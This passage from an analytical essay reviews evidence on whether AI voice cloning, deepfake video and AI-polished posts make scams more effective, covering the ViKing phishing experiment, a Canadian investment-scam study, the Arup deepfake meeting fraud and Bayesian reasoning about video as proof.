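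The researchers recruited 240 people online to play a secretary at an invented company. Each participant had a file of company information, some of it confidential, and took three calls. Two were harmless, such as one from a courier asking for an address. In the third, ViKing posed as a colleague or business partner and tried to get the chief executive's direct number, or the secretary's password or Social Security number. All the information was fictitious.

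Overall, 124 of the 240 (52%) disclosed what ViKing asked for. The rate fell steadily as the instructions contained more warnings.

| What participants had heard beforehand | Disclosed the information |
|---|---|
| Be professional | 46 of 60 (77%) |
| Secretaries should not give confidential information to unknown callers | 35 of 60 (58%) |
| The same, with examples such as passwords | 23 of 60 (38%) |
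| The company has already suffered phone attacks, and staff must protect its information | 20 of 60 (33%) |

The 77% is weak evidence of how many people would give away their own passwords. The participants had nothing to lose and were trying to be good secretaries, which most people take to mean being helpful on the phone. Only people who had already agreed to take part in studies involving deception could enrol. Most of the 1,099 people who signed up never finished, though many may have left before the first call. Figueiredo and colleagues warn against applying the rates directly to the real world.

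ViKing also doesn't show what the voice contributed, because no participant spoke to a human caller or received the same requests in writing. After the researchers revealed that the callers were AI, 82% of participants said they had realized this immediately or after a few exchanges. Some of that may be hindsight, but 52% disclosed the requested information, so if the 82% figure is accurate, at least a third of all participants recognized an AI and still complied. A secretary might reasonably assume that a courier or a software company uses automated callers, so an artificial voice isn't proof of a scam. But when a caller claims to be a grandson, the voice is supposed to be evidence of who he is, and recognizing it as artificial destroys the story.

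People who rated the voice as more realistic were somewhat more likely to have disclosed something, but the correlation was only 0.195. They gave these ratings after the calls, when they knew how they had behaved. ViKing's words could matter more than how realistic it sounded. When one participant asked for the chief executive's name, ViKing made one up, and the participant ended the call.

Researchers have since used live AI calls in much larger experiments on other subjects. Dolan (2026), in *Researchers used AI phone calls to test whether male voices are more politically persuasive*, describes one by the political scientist Ethan Busby and colleagues, in which about 4,300 American adults talked to an AI on the phone about defence spending or aid to the poor. Whether the AI sounded like a man or a woman made no meaningful difference to how far people changed their views. Changing a political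 opinion is very different from making a bank transfer, but research on scams lacks this method, which lets researchers change the voice while keeping everything else about the caller the same. They could also compare a phone call with a text chat run by the same model to measure the effect of speaking rather than typing.

### What an hour of calls earns

Even if a synthetic voice doesn't make people more likely to comply, it could increase the number of victims if it made calls cheaper. Heiding and colleagues estimate that a scammer who hired people at American wages would lose $27 per hour of calling. They estimate that an AI caller built on Llama, OpenAI's system or Play.AI would also lose money, while one built on Gemini, Sesame or ElevenLabs would make a profit of $1 to $3 an hour.

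That is a poor return on the effort of building the system. The researchers put development at 260 hours of an engineer's time, or about $16,120 at $62 an hour. At hourly profits of about $2.97 with ElevenLabs, $2.38 with Gemini and $1.03 with Sesame, a scammer would have to run one line continuously for 226, 282 or 655 days, respectively, to recover that cost.

But a scammer can run many calls at once. If 100 calls ran at the same time and each made the same profit, the ElevenLabs system would pay for itself in a little over two days and the Sesame system in about a week. A human caller can talk to only one person at a time, so hiring more callers multiplies the scammer's losses.

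The hourly profit of $1 to $3 could disappear if slightly fewer people paid than the researchers assumed, and what people say about a recording is an unreliable guide to how many would pay. The comparison with American wages also makes AI look more competitive than it is, because many scam call centres operate in countries where labour is far cheaper. ViKing's costs show that AI and human callers were close in cost in 2024. A 109-second scam call cost an average of 39 cents, or about $13 per hour of conversation, which is more than many of the world's call-centre workers earn. Speech synthesis accounted for 72% of that, so the cost of AI calls depends heavily on what voice companies charge.

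Heiding and colleagues conclude that the main current risk from AI voice phishing is automation, and that unusually persuasive AI callers remain a future possibility. Their evidence supports this reasonably well for generic voices, since the best AI systems performed about as well as human callers and could make far more calls. They did not test cloned voices of the listener's own relatives, so their results can't be used to judge how dangerous those clones are.

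Clones are also harder to use in bulk. An automated caller with a stock voice can work through a list of phone numbers, while a scammer who wants to imitate a grandson needs a recording of him and his grandmother's number. At the study's rates, a scammer would need almost four MasterCard calls to get as many "yes" or "unsure" answers as one call from the cloned sister. At ViKing's 2024 prices, the three extra calls would cost a little over a dollar.

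## AI-made text, images and video in investment offers

Fraudulent investment offers account for most of the AI-related losses reported to the FBI. They often reach people as social media posts or adverts, which AI can improve by rewriting the text or adding pictures and video. The Canadian experiment with six investment posts tests this more directly than most research, and its detailed results show how much of the improvement could have come from fabricated evidence.

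### Where the play money went

The Behavioural Insights Team randomly assigned 2,010 adults to four groups. Each participant divided $10,000 of play money among posts in a simulated social media feed. Three legitimate posts copied a fund from a large institution, an automated adviser registered in Canada and a popular cryptocurrency, and three scams imitated the same kinds of product. One group saw conventional scams. The other three saw AI-enhanced versions, and two of those groups also received some protection.

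| Group | People | Average put into the three scams |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional scams | 480 | $4,361 |
| AI-enhanced scams | 530 | $5,328 |
| AI-enhanced scams, after a warning | 511 | $4,771 |
| AI-enhanced scams, with browser labels | 489 | $3,682 |

The first two groups differ by $967, or 22% of $4,361, which confirms the headline figure. The raw difference is 9.7 percentage points. The published 9 points come from a statistical model that adjusts for age, gender, investment knowledge and whether the person already invests. The published averages and standard deviations give a 95% confidence interval of about $640 to $1,290 for the dollar difference, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

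Splitting the money evenly between scams and legitimate posts would have put $5,000 into scams. Participants shown conventional scams invested slightly less than that in them, while those shown AI-enhanced scams invested slightly more. They may not all have been fooled, since people who have to invest play money might knowingly gamble on the post with the wildest promises. Part of their pay depended on their portfolios, which after 12 simulated months were worth an average of $5,373 in the AI-enhanced group and $6,485 in the conventional group.

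### What the researchers changed in each post

| Product | Conventional scam | AI-enhanced scam |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange-traded fund (a basket of investments that trades like a share) | Guaranteed returns, a limited release, language errors | The same offer with the errors corrected and more persuasive wording |
| Automated trading | Heavy urgency, guaranteed earnings for signing up, language errors | An AI trading algorithm with unrealistic returns and claims of scarcity |
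| Cryptocurrency | Unrealistic returns, urgency, an emotional appeal, language errors | A polished AI-generated video with unrealistic returns and an expert's testimonial |

The video was the only change that resembled fabricated evidence, but it also differed from the original cryptocurrency post in other ways. The original post was urgent and emotional, and the video is not described as either. People may have preferred the video because it was less pushy or had no spelling mistakes, rather than because an expert vouched for the coin.

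The experiment compared polished AI scams with three conventional ones that all contained grammar or formatting errors. A scammer who writes well, or hires someone who does, could have fixed those errors without AI. The 22% figure is therefore a reasonable estimate of how much AI helps a careless scammer, but it probably overstates how much it helps a competent one.

The Behavioural Insights Team reports only combined results for the three scams. Separate averages would help but would be hard to interpret, because the posts all drew on the same $10,000. If the video had drawn money away from the trading algorithm, the video would have looked persuasive even though the total lost to scams stayed the same.

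The researchers could have randomly chosen the old or new version of each post, separately for each participant. This would have produced eight different feeds, and about half the participants would have seen each improvement. With the 1,010 people in the first two groups, the researchers would have had a four-in-five chance of detecting an improvement that added about $470 to the total. If the three improvements contributed equally, at about $320 each, the same chance of detecting each one would have required roughly 2,100 people, close to the size of the whole experiment.

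Financial knowledge seems to have protected people mainly against the conventional scams. People who answered all three knowledge questions correctly put 39% of their money into conventional scams and 54% into AI-enhanced ones. For those who got none right, the figures were 51% and 58%. Knowledgeable people may have relied on clumsy writing as a warning sign and lost that advantage when AI corrected it. But only about 130 people in each group answered all three questions correctly, and the researchers suggest these comparisons only as leads for further study.

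The Ontario Securities Commission's press release, *OSC research finds AI-enhanced scams pose significant risk to investors*, mentions deepfakes and voice cloning in the sentence before it gives the 22% figure. A reader could easily conclude, mistakenly, that the experiment tested deepfakes.

### A warning beforehand and a label on the post

One of the protected groups first saw a post that appeared to come from a trusted source such as a regulator. It showed an example of a scam and listed common warning signs. Psychologists call this inoculation, because it exposes people to a weakened version of the trick. The post reduced the amount people put into the scams by 10%. The warning was still fresh, however, and the Behavioural Insights Team notes that in other research the effect fades with time.

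The other group saw labels from a simulated browser plug-in that marked suspicious posts as medium risk (yellow) or high risk (red) and estimated the probability of a scam. The labels reduced the amount people put into the scams by 31%, to less than people had put into the conventional scams without labels.

The warning and the labels both reduced the amount invested in scams more than the number of people who invested. The warning cut the share of people who invested in at least one scam by only 4%, and the labels cut it by 18%. Someone who sends a real scammer a smaller first payment has still been defrauded, and the scammer can come back for more.

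The plug-in labelled all three scams, which is unrealistically good detection, and one legitimate post that had a feature common in scams. Based on the published averages, people put $4,739 into the four labelled posts and $3,682 of that into the scams, which leaves $1,057 for the legitimate one. Without labels, the average legitimate post attracted $1,557. If this post would otherwise have attracted about that much, the label reduced investment in it by 32%, almost exactly the same percentage as for the scams.

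So people seem to have avoided any post with a label. The label's colour apparently made little difference, with $2,406 going to posts marked red and $2,333 to posts marked yellow. A real plug-in would help only to the extent that it was accurate, and a scam it missed might even benefit from having no label. The Behavioural Insights Team cite research on political misinformation in which people judged unlabelled posts to be more accurate after seeing labels on others.

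We can't learn much about AI in particular from the results for either protection, because no group saw the conventional scams with a warning or labels. The warning might have worked just as well against those scams.

### Deepfakes of public figures

The AI-generated video showed an expert viewers would not have recognized. The Behavioural Insights Team considered deepfakes "inappropriate" to test. They expected people to find deepfakes more convincing than most other scams, so they thought their experiment might understate the danger.

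An Ontario man invested US$11,000 in 2023 after seeing a video in which Justin Trudeau and Elon Musk appeared to endorse a trading platform. Another Ontario investor lost $750,000 after a deepfake of a public figure led to a website offering shares. That investor entered contact details and then downloaded remote-access software, which the scammers used to take the money. The deepfake may have been essential for getting the investor to the website, but the largest loss came after the software download, which any plausible adviser might have talked the investor through.

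In *Antecedents of Trust in Deepfakes*, Gal and Bulgurcu (2025) tested 326 university students with deepfakes of public figures on a mock social media platform. The study used two videos, which Toronto Metropolitan University describes in *Designing safeguards against deepfake deception in the digital age* (2026). Barack Obama appeared to ask for donations in one, and Dr. Oz, a US government official, appeared to promote a dubious health product in the other. Both videos urged viewers to click a link and make a small payment.

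Some students saw an on-screen statement that the video was a deepfake, and the researchers also varied the number of likes and comments. The statement made the information seem lower in quality and the source less credible, which in turn lowered trust. More likes and comments improved the perceived quality of the information but had little effect on trust. According to Toronto Metropolitan University, a "small but noteworthy percentage" of students trusted the videos enough to follow the instructions in them.

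The experiment can't show how much the deepfakes added, because every student saw one. Some people would donate after reading the same appeal from an unknown campaign, and others would if the written appeal were in Obama's name. Comparing those two written appeals would measure the effect of using Obama's name, which a scammer can do for free. Isolating the effect of the deepfake would require comparing the written message in Obama's name with the video.

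Emett, Eulerich and colleagues (2024), in *Short and Synthetically Distort*, studied how retail investors (members of the public who invest their own money) react to deepfake financial news. The title refers to "short and distort", a scheme in which someone bets that a share price will fall and then spreads false bad news about the company. Victims sell their shares without sending the schemer anything, so this isn't quite scam compliance, but the experiments did measure investment judgments.

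In the first two experiments, investors reacted more strongly to more realistic audio and video deepfakes. In the third, some people made quick investment judgments and others assessed whether the news was credible. Those who assessed credibility could tell the cruder deepfakes were not credible but struggled with the realistic ones. Both kinds strongly influenced the people who made investment judgments.

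If this holds for scams, a crude fake can work even on someone who would recognize it as fake if asked. The findings on realism don't fit easily with the voice-phishing survey, in which a caller's persuasiveness predicted compliance better than a human-sounding voice did. The difference may be because a caller can make up for a strange voice with a good argument, while a short news clip persuades mainly by seeming authentic.

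Future experiments could make the investment decision more realistic at modest cost. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), which tests AI conversation rather than forged evidence, people first choose how to divide an imaginary sum among several funds. They then receive a small real bonus (£1, $1 or ₹180), which they can keep or invest in the strategy they chose. The bonus is far smaller than a person's life savings, but participants can refuse to invest it, an option the Canadian participants did not have.

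### Pictures that prove nothing

A forged image could increase compliance even if nobody treats it as evidence. In *Nonprobative photographs (or words) inflate truthiness*, Newman, Garry and colleagues (2012) studied photographs that are related to a claim but provide no evidence for it. They showed students the names of celebrities and asked half of them to judge quickly whether the claim "This famous person is alive" was true or false. The other half judged the claim "This famous person is dead". Some names appeared with a photo of the person at work, such as the New Zealand politician John Key at a podium.

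For unfamiliar names, a photo made students more likely to answer "true", whether the claim was that the person was alive or that the person was dead. If they had treated the photo as evidence that the person was alive, it should have made the claim that the person was dead seem less likely. In a later experiment, photos had the same effect on difficult trivia, such as whether macadamia nuts belong to the same evolutionary family as peaches.

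Across the four experiments, the extra information accounted for 5% to 19% of the variation in students' tendency to say "true" that other factors didn't explain (partial eta squared of 0.05 to 0.19). One experiment also tested short verbal descriptions of the photos, such as "white male" and "podium", and these worked about as well as the photos. Newman and colleagues suggest that any related detail makes a claim easier to imagine, and that people mistake this ease for a sign of truth.

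In a later study closer to investing, *Evidence that photos promote rosiness for claims about the future*, Newman, Azad and colleagues (2016) asked people whether unfamiliar commodities would rise or fall in price. A plain photo of the commodity, such as a lump of manganese, made people 10 percentage points more likely to believe that it would be worth more in three months (95% confidence interval 8 to 12). The photo had almost no effect on the belief that it would be worth less (1 point, −3 to 5). In another experiment, photos also made people more likely to believe that they would make a profit if they bought the commodity that day.

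That helps scammers, who promise profits rather than losses. Photos may also help sell products. In *Photos that increase feelings of learning promote positive evaluations*, pictures next to invented wine names improved people's opinions of the wines and made them seem to taste better. But photos can also make people less likely to believe a claim. In *When Photos Backfire*, Zhang, Newman and Schwarz (2018) found that when a claim compares two things, a photo of the first makes people more likely to accept the claim, and a photo of the second makes them less likely to. A photo of gold bars could therefore weaken a scammer's claim that a new coin is safer than gold.

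The commodity results don't show an added effect of 10 points on compliance, because participants followed their gut feeling, answered within a couple of seconds and risked no money. People usually have time to think when deciding whether to invest their savings, though they may not when deciding whether to click on an advert.

These findings make experiments on forged images harder to interpret. If an offer with a fake photo of a gold mine attracts more money than the same offer in plain text, people may have taken the photo as proof that the mine exists, or the photo may only have made the offer easier to picture. Researchers could separate the two effects by adding a group that sees a stock photo of gold, clearly marked as an illustration, which would make the offer easier to picture without any forgery. The Ontario video raises the same problem because it gave people something to look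 at as well as a false witness.

The BIT researchers also describe scams that use fake demonstration accounts with impressive trading results. A screen that appears to show the target's own balance growing could be far more persuasive than a picture of gold, because it looks like a record of what the target's money has already earned. None of the experiments described here tested such a screen.

### Watching a video and reading its transcript

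In a much larger study of what video adds to words, *The (minimal) persuasive advantage of political video over text*, Wittenberg, Tappin and colleagues (2021) ran two experiments with 7,609 Americans and 72 short clips. The first used political adverts and the second used popular YouTube clips about COVID-19. For each message, participants watched the video, read a transcript or received no message. The transcript reproduced every spoken word and described the important images, so it gave readers the same information as the video. This is close to comparing a grandmother who watches a video of her arrested grandson with one who hears a full description of it.

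The table gives the results in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers spread around the average.

| Comparison | Political adverts | COVID-19 clips |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that the events happened: video minus transcript | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| Agreement with the message: video minus transcript | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Willingness to share: video minus transcript | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Agreement with the message: transcript minus no message | 0.07 | 0.14 |

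Video made people moderately more likely to believe that an event had happened but only slightly more likely to agree with the message. The largest effect any clip had on agreement was smaller than the smallest effect any clip had on belief.

As an illustration, suppose that people's willingness to pay a scammer follows a bell curve and that the most willing 20% pay after reading a description of the evidence. If watching the video instead raised everyone's willingness by 0.08 to 0.11 standard deviations, 22% to 23% would pay, an increase of 2 or 3 percentage points. If it raised willingness by 0.26 to 0.28 standard deviations, 28% to 29% would pay, an increase of 8 or 9 points.

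Which case is closer depends on what the target needs to believe. Somebody can be certain that Bernie Sanders called for free college tuition and still oppose it, because the recording proves only that he said it. In a family emergency scam, a grandmother who believes that her grandson is in jail doesn't need much more persuasion to pay, so the larger figures may be the better guide. A celebrity endorsement falls in between, because the target has to believe both that Musk recommended the platform and that his recommendation is worth following.

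The clips in these experiments were not deepfakes, and a deepfake may lose some of video's advantage if viewers notice flaws. Barari, Lucas and Munger (2025), in *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media*, made deepfakes with a professional actor and found them about as credible as the same kind of misinformation in text or audio. *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds*, a WashU report on the study, says that viewers recognized sensational deepfakes more often. Only 21% correctly identified a clip in which Hillary Clinton appeared to make a mild point about her opponent's tax plan. A fake video of a billionaire promising to triple everyone's money is therefore probably easier to recognize than one of a fund manager calmly recommending a bond.

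Deepfakes may still help scammers by drawing more attention than text. Hendrix (2021), in *Researchers*, an article for Tech Policy Press, quotes David Rand, one of the researchers behind the transcript experiments, as saying that the work "doesn't say deepfakes are not a problem, everybody go home". Wittenberg and colleagues point out that people scrolling social media may pay more attention to video than to text, whereas their own participants received the message in whichever form the researchers chose. The Canadian investors were likewise shown all six posts. If a video made twice as many people stop to look at an offer, a scammer could gain about twice as many victims even if the video persuaded each viewer no better than text.

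## Fakes supplied when the target asks for proof

In most of the experiments so far, researchers decided who would see a fake and showed it to everyone in that group. Scammers can instead tell the story first and produce a fake only for people who hesitate and want proof. The strongest argument that fabricated evidence has a large effect is that it may change little for people who already believe the story but a great deal for people who are about to hang up.

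### How an average can hide the doubters

Suppose a scammer calls 1,000 people. After hearing the story, 200 pay, and 700 would refuse whatever he showed them. The other 100 say they will pay only if they can see him on video. If he makes an excuse, 10 of the 100 pay anyway. If he appears on screen with a convincing fake face, 60 pay.

The fake raises the number of payers from 210 to 260, an added effect of 5 percentage points. Among the people who asked for proof, it adds 50 points. If the fake changes nothing for anybody else, the two are related simply:

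overall added effect = share who ask for proof × added effect among those who ask

An experiment that showed the video to a random half of all targets would need about 2,250 people to have an 80% chance of detecting the 5-point difference. Researchers could instead wait until a target asked for proof, then decide at random whether to supply it. They would then need about 40 people who asked, which would take 400 calls at these rates.

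There may be many such people. In the fake-agency experiment with older adults, 97 of the 203 who spoke to the agent were wary, and some of them asked what the agency was. The agent could answer only in words. Nobody knows how many would have complied if they had seen a man with a badge on video.

### How much a video call should prove

Bayes' rule describes how far a piece of evidence should change someone's mind. In its odds form:

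odds that the caller is genuine, after the video = odds before the video × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the chance that a genuine caller could appear on video, divided by the chance that a scammer could. Suppose a target thinks there is a 20% chance that the caller is genuine, or odds of 1 to 4. Suppose also that half of genuine callers could appear on video when asked, but only 1% of scammers could. The likelihood ratio is then 0.5 / 0.01 = 50, so if the caller appears, the odds become 50 to 4, or a probability of about 93%. If better software lets 40% of scammers appear, the ratio falls to 0.5 / 0.4 = 1.25, and the probability is only about 24%.

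Counting calls gives the same answer. Out of 1,000 calls, 200 are genuine, and 100 of those callers can appear on video. If 1% of the 800 scammers can also appear on video, 8 of them do, so 100 of the 108 callers on video are genuine. If 40% can, 320 of them do, so 100 of the 420 are genuine.

Someone who learned to trust video when few scammers could fake it will still be 93% sure that a caller is genuine when she should be 24% sure. She reasons correctly from an outdated estimate of how many scammers can fake video, and scammers can exploit her until she corrects it. If she pays only when she thinks the caller is more likely genuine than not, video should stop convincing her once more than one in eight scammers can fake it.

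The effect also depends on how suspicious she was to begin with.

| Chance the caller is genuine, before the video | After the video, if 1% of scammers can fake it | After the video, if 40% can |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 34% | 1% |
| 5% | 72% | 6% |
| 20% | 93% | 24% |
| 50% | 98% | 56% |
| 80% | 99.5% | 83% |

The video should mainly change the decisions of people with moderate doubts. Someone who starts out 80% sure that the request is real would probably have paid without the video, and someone who starts at 1% should still refuse after seeing it.

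As fakes become common, the target also learns less from a caller's failure to appear on video. When 1% of scammers can fake a video, a caller who can't appear has an 11% chance of being genuine, compared with 93% for one who can. When 40% can fake one, the chances are 17% and 24%, so asking for a video hardly helps.

### A suspicious email and a meeting full of colleagues

In the best-known case of a fake persuading a doubtful target, scammers stole from Arup, a British engineering firm, in January 2024. A finance worker in its Hong Kong office received an email about a secret transaction, apparently from the company's chief financial officer in Britain. He suspected phishing, according to SC Media. He then joined a video meeting with the "CFO" and several others. Hong Kong police said he felt reassured because they "looked and sounded just like colleagues he recognized", Dezeen reported,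 citing CNN. He made 15 transfers worth HK$200 million (about $25.6 million).

The meeting was a much weaker test than it seemed. In *LCQ9*, a June 2024 written reply to a lawmaker, Hong Kong's security secretary explained that the scammers had made the video beforehand from public clips of the executive. They ended the meeting on a pretext and sent the remaining payment instructions by instant message. The worker never interacted with them during the meeting, so one unexpected question might have exposed the fraud. A police inspector quoted in The Standard's *HK's first deepfake video conference scam involving HK$200 million* suggested that nobody asked one because subordinates generally don't interrupt their bosses.

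None of these accounts mentions the worker asking for a video. The scammers invited him to the meeting themselves, which suggests they expected an email alone to raise doubts. He had good reason to trust a face more than an email because fake meetings were rare. Hong Kong police began counting deepfake frauds separately in 2023 and had recorded only three by the end of May 2024, including this one.

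The other faces probably reassured him more than they should have. A police superintendent quoted in Kong's *‘Everyone looked real’* said that victims in earlier cases had been tricked in one-to-one calls. Anyone with the software and footage to fake one colleague can probably fake four, so seeing a whole group should have made him only slightly more confident than seeing the CFO alone. The group would have been much stronger evidence if each fake were independently difficult. In that case, if 1% of scammers could fake one colleague, only one in 100 million could fake four.

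Other pressures pushed him towards paying. The Standard reports that the scammers contacted staff by WhatsApp, email and one-to-one video calls. Ashraf lists authority, urgency, secrecy and the apparent agreement of colleagues, all applied at once. Ashraf also classes the time the worker had to decide as "same-day", but The Standard reports that he made the payments within a week, so he may have had several days to ring London. He discovered the fraud when he eventually checked with head office. Rob Greig, Arup's chief information officer, suggests the term "technology-enhanced social engineering" in the World Economic Forum's *This engineering firm was hit by a deepfake fraud*.

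A similar scam in Singapore made more use of conventional props. The Singapore Police Force's *Singapore And Hong Kong Police Force Recover Over $670,000 In A Scam* (2025) describes a finance director who heard from a fake chief financial officer on WhatsApp, spoke by phone to a fake lawyer and signed a non-disclosure agreement. He then joined a Zoom meeting with a deepfake of his chief executive, and paid more than US$499,000 the next day. The agreement, which a competent forger could have written without AI, gave him a formal reason not to consult anyone. When the scammers asked for another US$1.4 million, he realized he had been scammed and alerted the bank. The police recovered or froze nearly all the money.

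According to FM magazine's *How accountants can combat the rising threat of deepfake fraud*, a finance employee in China's Shaanxi province transferred 1.86 million yuan ($258,000) after seeing a fake video of her boss, then discovered the fraud when she phoned him. She and the Arup worker both had a reliable way to check but used it too late. A fake can succeed by delaying that check for only a day or two.

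### Photographs sent with a ransom demand

Families who receive a ransom demand want proof that their relative is alive. In its notice on virtual kidnapping, the FBI says criminals typically make contact by text message and send an altered photo afterwards. It gives no figures on how many targets had asked for proof or how many paid.

A weak fake may be enough here because the stakes are different. Arup's finance worker should have wanted to be nearly certain before sending HK$200 million to unfamiliar accounts. A mother might pay a ransom if she thought there was even a 5% chance that the threat was real. Suppose the text message alone makes her think the chance is 2%, or odds of 1 to 49. A photo with a likelihood ratio of about 2.6 would raise that to 5%, but reaching 50% would take a ratio of 49. A mediocre photo that she sees for a few seconds could plausibly have a ratio of 2.6, but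 not 49.

By the same reasoning, fabricated evidence changes the outcome only for people who wouldn't pay after the threat alone. A mother who thinks the chance is 6% after reading the threat will pay without a photo, and so will one too frightened to think about chances.

The FBI advises people to try to contact the relative before considering payment. If the relative answers, that usually shows whether the claim is true. The FBI also warns people who post about a missing person that scammers may contact them with false information. But these families can't call the missing person to check, and they already know something is wrong. They may be the most likely to believe an altered photo, though many might also believe a claim without one.

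### Faces swapped during a live call

In an online romance, the usual doubt is whether the person in the photos exists. Scammers who can't fake a live call have long avoided making one. In *What Five Minutes of Live Video Can Reveal* (Ahearn, 2026), a private consultant recalls a fraudster who claimed to be on an oil rig where a video call could cause an explosion. Others sat in dark rooms, and one sent a video in which he held a printed face over his own.

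Scammers who use face-swapping software don't need excuses, because it replaces their face with another one during the call. 404 Media's *The Age of Realtime Deepfake Fraud Is Here* describes footage of a young man at a laptop who appears to an elderly woman as a much older man with a greying beard. He compliments her and she laughs. Unlike the Arup recording, he could reply to her.

Hong Kong police arrested 27 people in 2024 over a romance scam that took about $46 million from men across Asia. Lo reports in *Hong Kong fraudsters use deepfake tech to swindle love-struck men* that the gang swapped its members' faces for those of attractive women in video calls. Yeung writes in *Deepfake romance scam raked in $46 million from men across Asia* that the calls strengthened the victims' belief that the romance was real. The gang also had a training manual with instructions to study each man's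 outlook, invent a suitable persona and describe a future together, and it sent the men to a fake cryptocurrency platform. The $46 million came from the whole operation, so it is unclear how much of it was due to the calls.

Gressel and colleagues interviewed 34 people who had worked inside scam operations about their use of AI since mid-2024. At least three-quarters described fake faces or voices, typically in short "verification" calls. The researchers also say that video calls with victims are rare. Both can be true if nearly every operation has the software but uses it on only a few targets, perhaps those who insist on a video call.

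The same interviews also provide evidence against the argument about doubters. Operators look for people with little scepticism and drop those with "persistent doubts" early, because building a relationship takes weeks. The most suspicious people may therefore never receive a fake call, and many who do may already trust the scammer. In the researchers' own week-long experiment, volunteers complied with an AI partner's request without any call. Still, a face-swapped call takes minutes, so scammers may now keep pursuing moderately doubtful targets who would once have taken too much time.

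The probabilities used in Bayes' rule can quickly go out of date, as checks on live video show. In June 2024 the Hong Kong government advised people to ask a caller to turn their head and to watch for anything odd on the screen. In May 2025 IFEC (2025), Hong Kong's investor education body, was still passing on police advice to ask for specific gestures. But when a reporter for 404 Media's *‘HELLO BOSS’* tested face-swapping software marketed to scammers, the man wearing the reporter's face pinched his cheek, covered his nose and stroked his chin without breaking the illusion. Someone who relied on that check would have been more confident in the fake than if she had not checked at all.

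In September 2026, Ahearn was still recommending live conversation as a safeguard, although two months earlier Fortune (2026) had described a UN report that crime networks in Southeast Asia use real-time deepfakes in video calls. A call can still expose a scammer who lacks such software, and Ahearn's own cases suggest that many do, but it is dangerous to treat a successful call as proof.

### Models, uniforms and small withdrawals

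Scammers can also satisfy a request for video by putting a real person on the call. Frank on Fraud's *Beautiful Scammers For Hire. Will Travel Too*, a post on an industry blog, describes an advert offering scammers "real-life models" for video calls, identity checks and in-person meetings. Gressel and colleagues found that some operations use "brief stand-ins" instead of deepfakes. Unlike a deepfake, a hired model has no digital flaws to notice and can meet the target in person, but the scammer has to pay her, and she has to match the photos the target has already seen.

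ICIJ (2026), a network of investigative journalists, reviewed videos of a related practice on some dating platforms, in which a model reads declarations of love from a script. The platforms deny paying models to pose as genuine dates, but acknowledge working with marketing firms that find models and employ "chat operators", who build up the models' profiles and translate their love notes in real time.

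In "digital arrest" scams, a caller posing as a police officer accuses the target of a crime and orders them to stay on a video call until they have paid. The target has never met the officer, so an actor in uniform at an official-looking desk can play the part without copying anyone's face. AI may save the scammer the cost of a set. Biometric Update, reporting on the UN's findings, notes that a fake police background takes little more than copying and pasting.

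People who have already lost money to a scam have particular reason to ask for proof. The FBI warned in 2026 that criminals were defrauding scam victims again by posing as staff who handle complaints to the bureau. These criminals use AI-generated videos, but also copies of official websites, which can be made without AI.

For investors, the most persuasive proof may be a successful withdrawal. Gressel and colleagues report that scammers often let victims withdraw small sums from a fake trading platform before pressing them to invest more. One trafficking victim who had worked in a compound in Cambodia had heard that a replica trading site cost little more than $200. A scammer can arrange a small withdrawal almost as easily as a real broker can, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1, even though it seems to settle the investor's most important doubt, whether they can get their money out.

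| What the target doubts | AI-made answer | Answer without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Did my boss really send this? | A recorded or live meeting with copied faces | A fake lawyer and a signed agreement |
| Has somebody taken my relative? | A generated photo or video | A conventionally edited photo |
| Is the person I met online real? | A face-swapped call | A hired model |
| Is this a police officer? | A generated office behind the caller | A uniform and a staged office |
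| Can I get my money out? | A generated account statement | A small real withdrawal |

AI's advantage is clearest in the first row. An actor can play a stranger, but very few could pass for a particular chief financial officer to a colleague. The fake lawyer and the agreement support the story but don't prove that the boss sent the message. In the other rows, AI mainly saves the scammer money, time or the trouble of finding a suitable person.

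### Would they have paid anyway?

No case can show whether the victim would have paid without the fake. The Arup case comes closest, because the worker reportedly had doubts before the meeting and lost them after it. But a persuasive phone call from a supposed lawyer, or even a second email, might also have overcome his doubts. Companies regularly pay scammers without seeing a video, and complaints mentioning AI accounted for only 1% of the business email compromise losses reported to the FBI for 2025. The worker also gave his account of what had reassured him after he had sent HK$200 million of his employer's money, when he had a strong motive to remember the fakes as convincing.

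Cases become known mostly when the fake works. If 50 other finance workers had seen a similar meeting that month and called head office, few newspapers would have reported it. In the same reply, the Hong Kong government says police had identified 21 online deepfake clips that impersonated officials or celebrities, and had received no report of anyone being defrauded as a direct result. Some victims may not have come forward, and the police had the clips removed. The clips were also public, while the scammers made the Arup meeting for staff at one company. This difference fits the idea that a fake works best when it answers a particular person's doubt, but one success and 21 apparent failures are far too few to establish it.

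Criminals' own records could provide better evidence because they can include targets who left as well as those who paid. Police recovered more than 100 phones from the $46 million romance operation. If the conversations survive, they should include men who asked for a video call and then left. Investigators could compare men who asked shortly before the gang began swapping faces with men who asked shortly afterwards. This would be weaker evidence than an experiment because the gang might have improved its scripts at the same time.

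## Detection, suspicion and warnings

Much of the worry about fabricated evidence comes from studies in which people fail to tell AI-made recordings from real ones. Most studies don't test whether that failure makes people pay, or whether people who notice a fake refuse. Pasternak, Jadhav and colleagues (2026), in *What I See is What I Hear*, state that they measured whether viewers judged clips to be real, not what viewers might do afterwards.

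### Two links between a fake and a payment

Let *s* be the share of targets who spot a fake, *a* the compliance rate among them, and *b* the rate among those who miss it. Then:

compliance = *s* × *a* + (1 − *s*) × *b*

The rates below are invented.

| Comply after spotting the fake (*a*) | Comply after missing it (*b*) | Overall, if 60% spot it | Overall, if 40% spot it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | 19% | 26% |
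| 30% | 40% | 34% | 36% |

A more realistic fake lowers *s*. In the first row, this raises the share of people who pay by 7 percentage points, because hardly anyone who spots the fake pays. In the second row, the share rises by only 2 points, because most of those who would pay do so whether or not they spot the fake. Recognition studies estimate *s* but not *a* or *b*, so they can't show which row is closer to the truth.

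### Calling everything fake

Even *s* is easy to get wrong. Somebody who calls every clip fake will be right about 100% of the fakes and 0% of the genuine clips. Psychologists call a tendency to favour one answer response bias. To separate it from real ability, researchers compare how often people call fakes fake with how often they call genuine items fake. A standard measure of the difference is:

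*d′* = *z*(share of fakes called fake) − *z*(share of genuine items called fake)

Here *z* converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations. A *d′* of 0 means that people can't tell fake from real, however many of the fakes they correctly identify.

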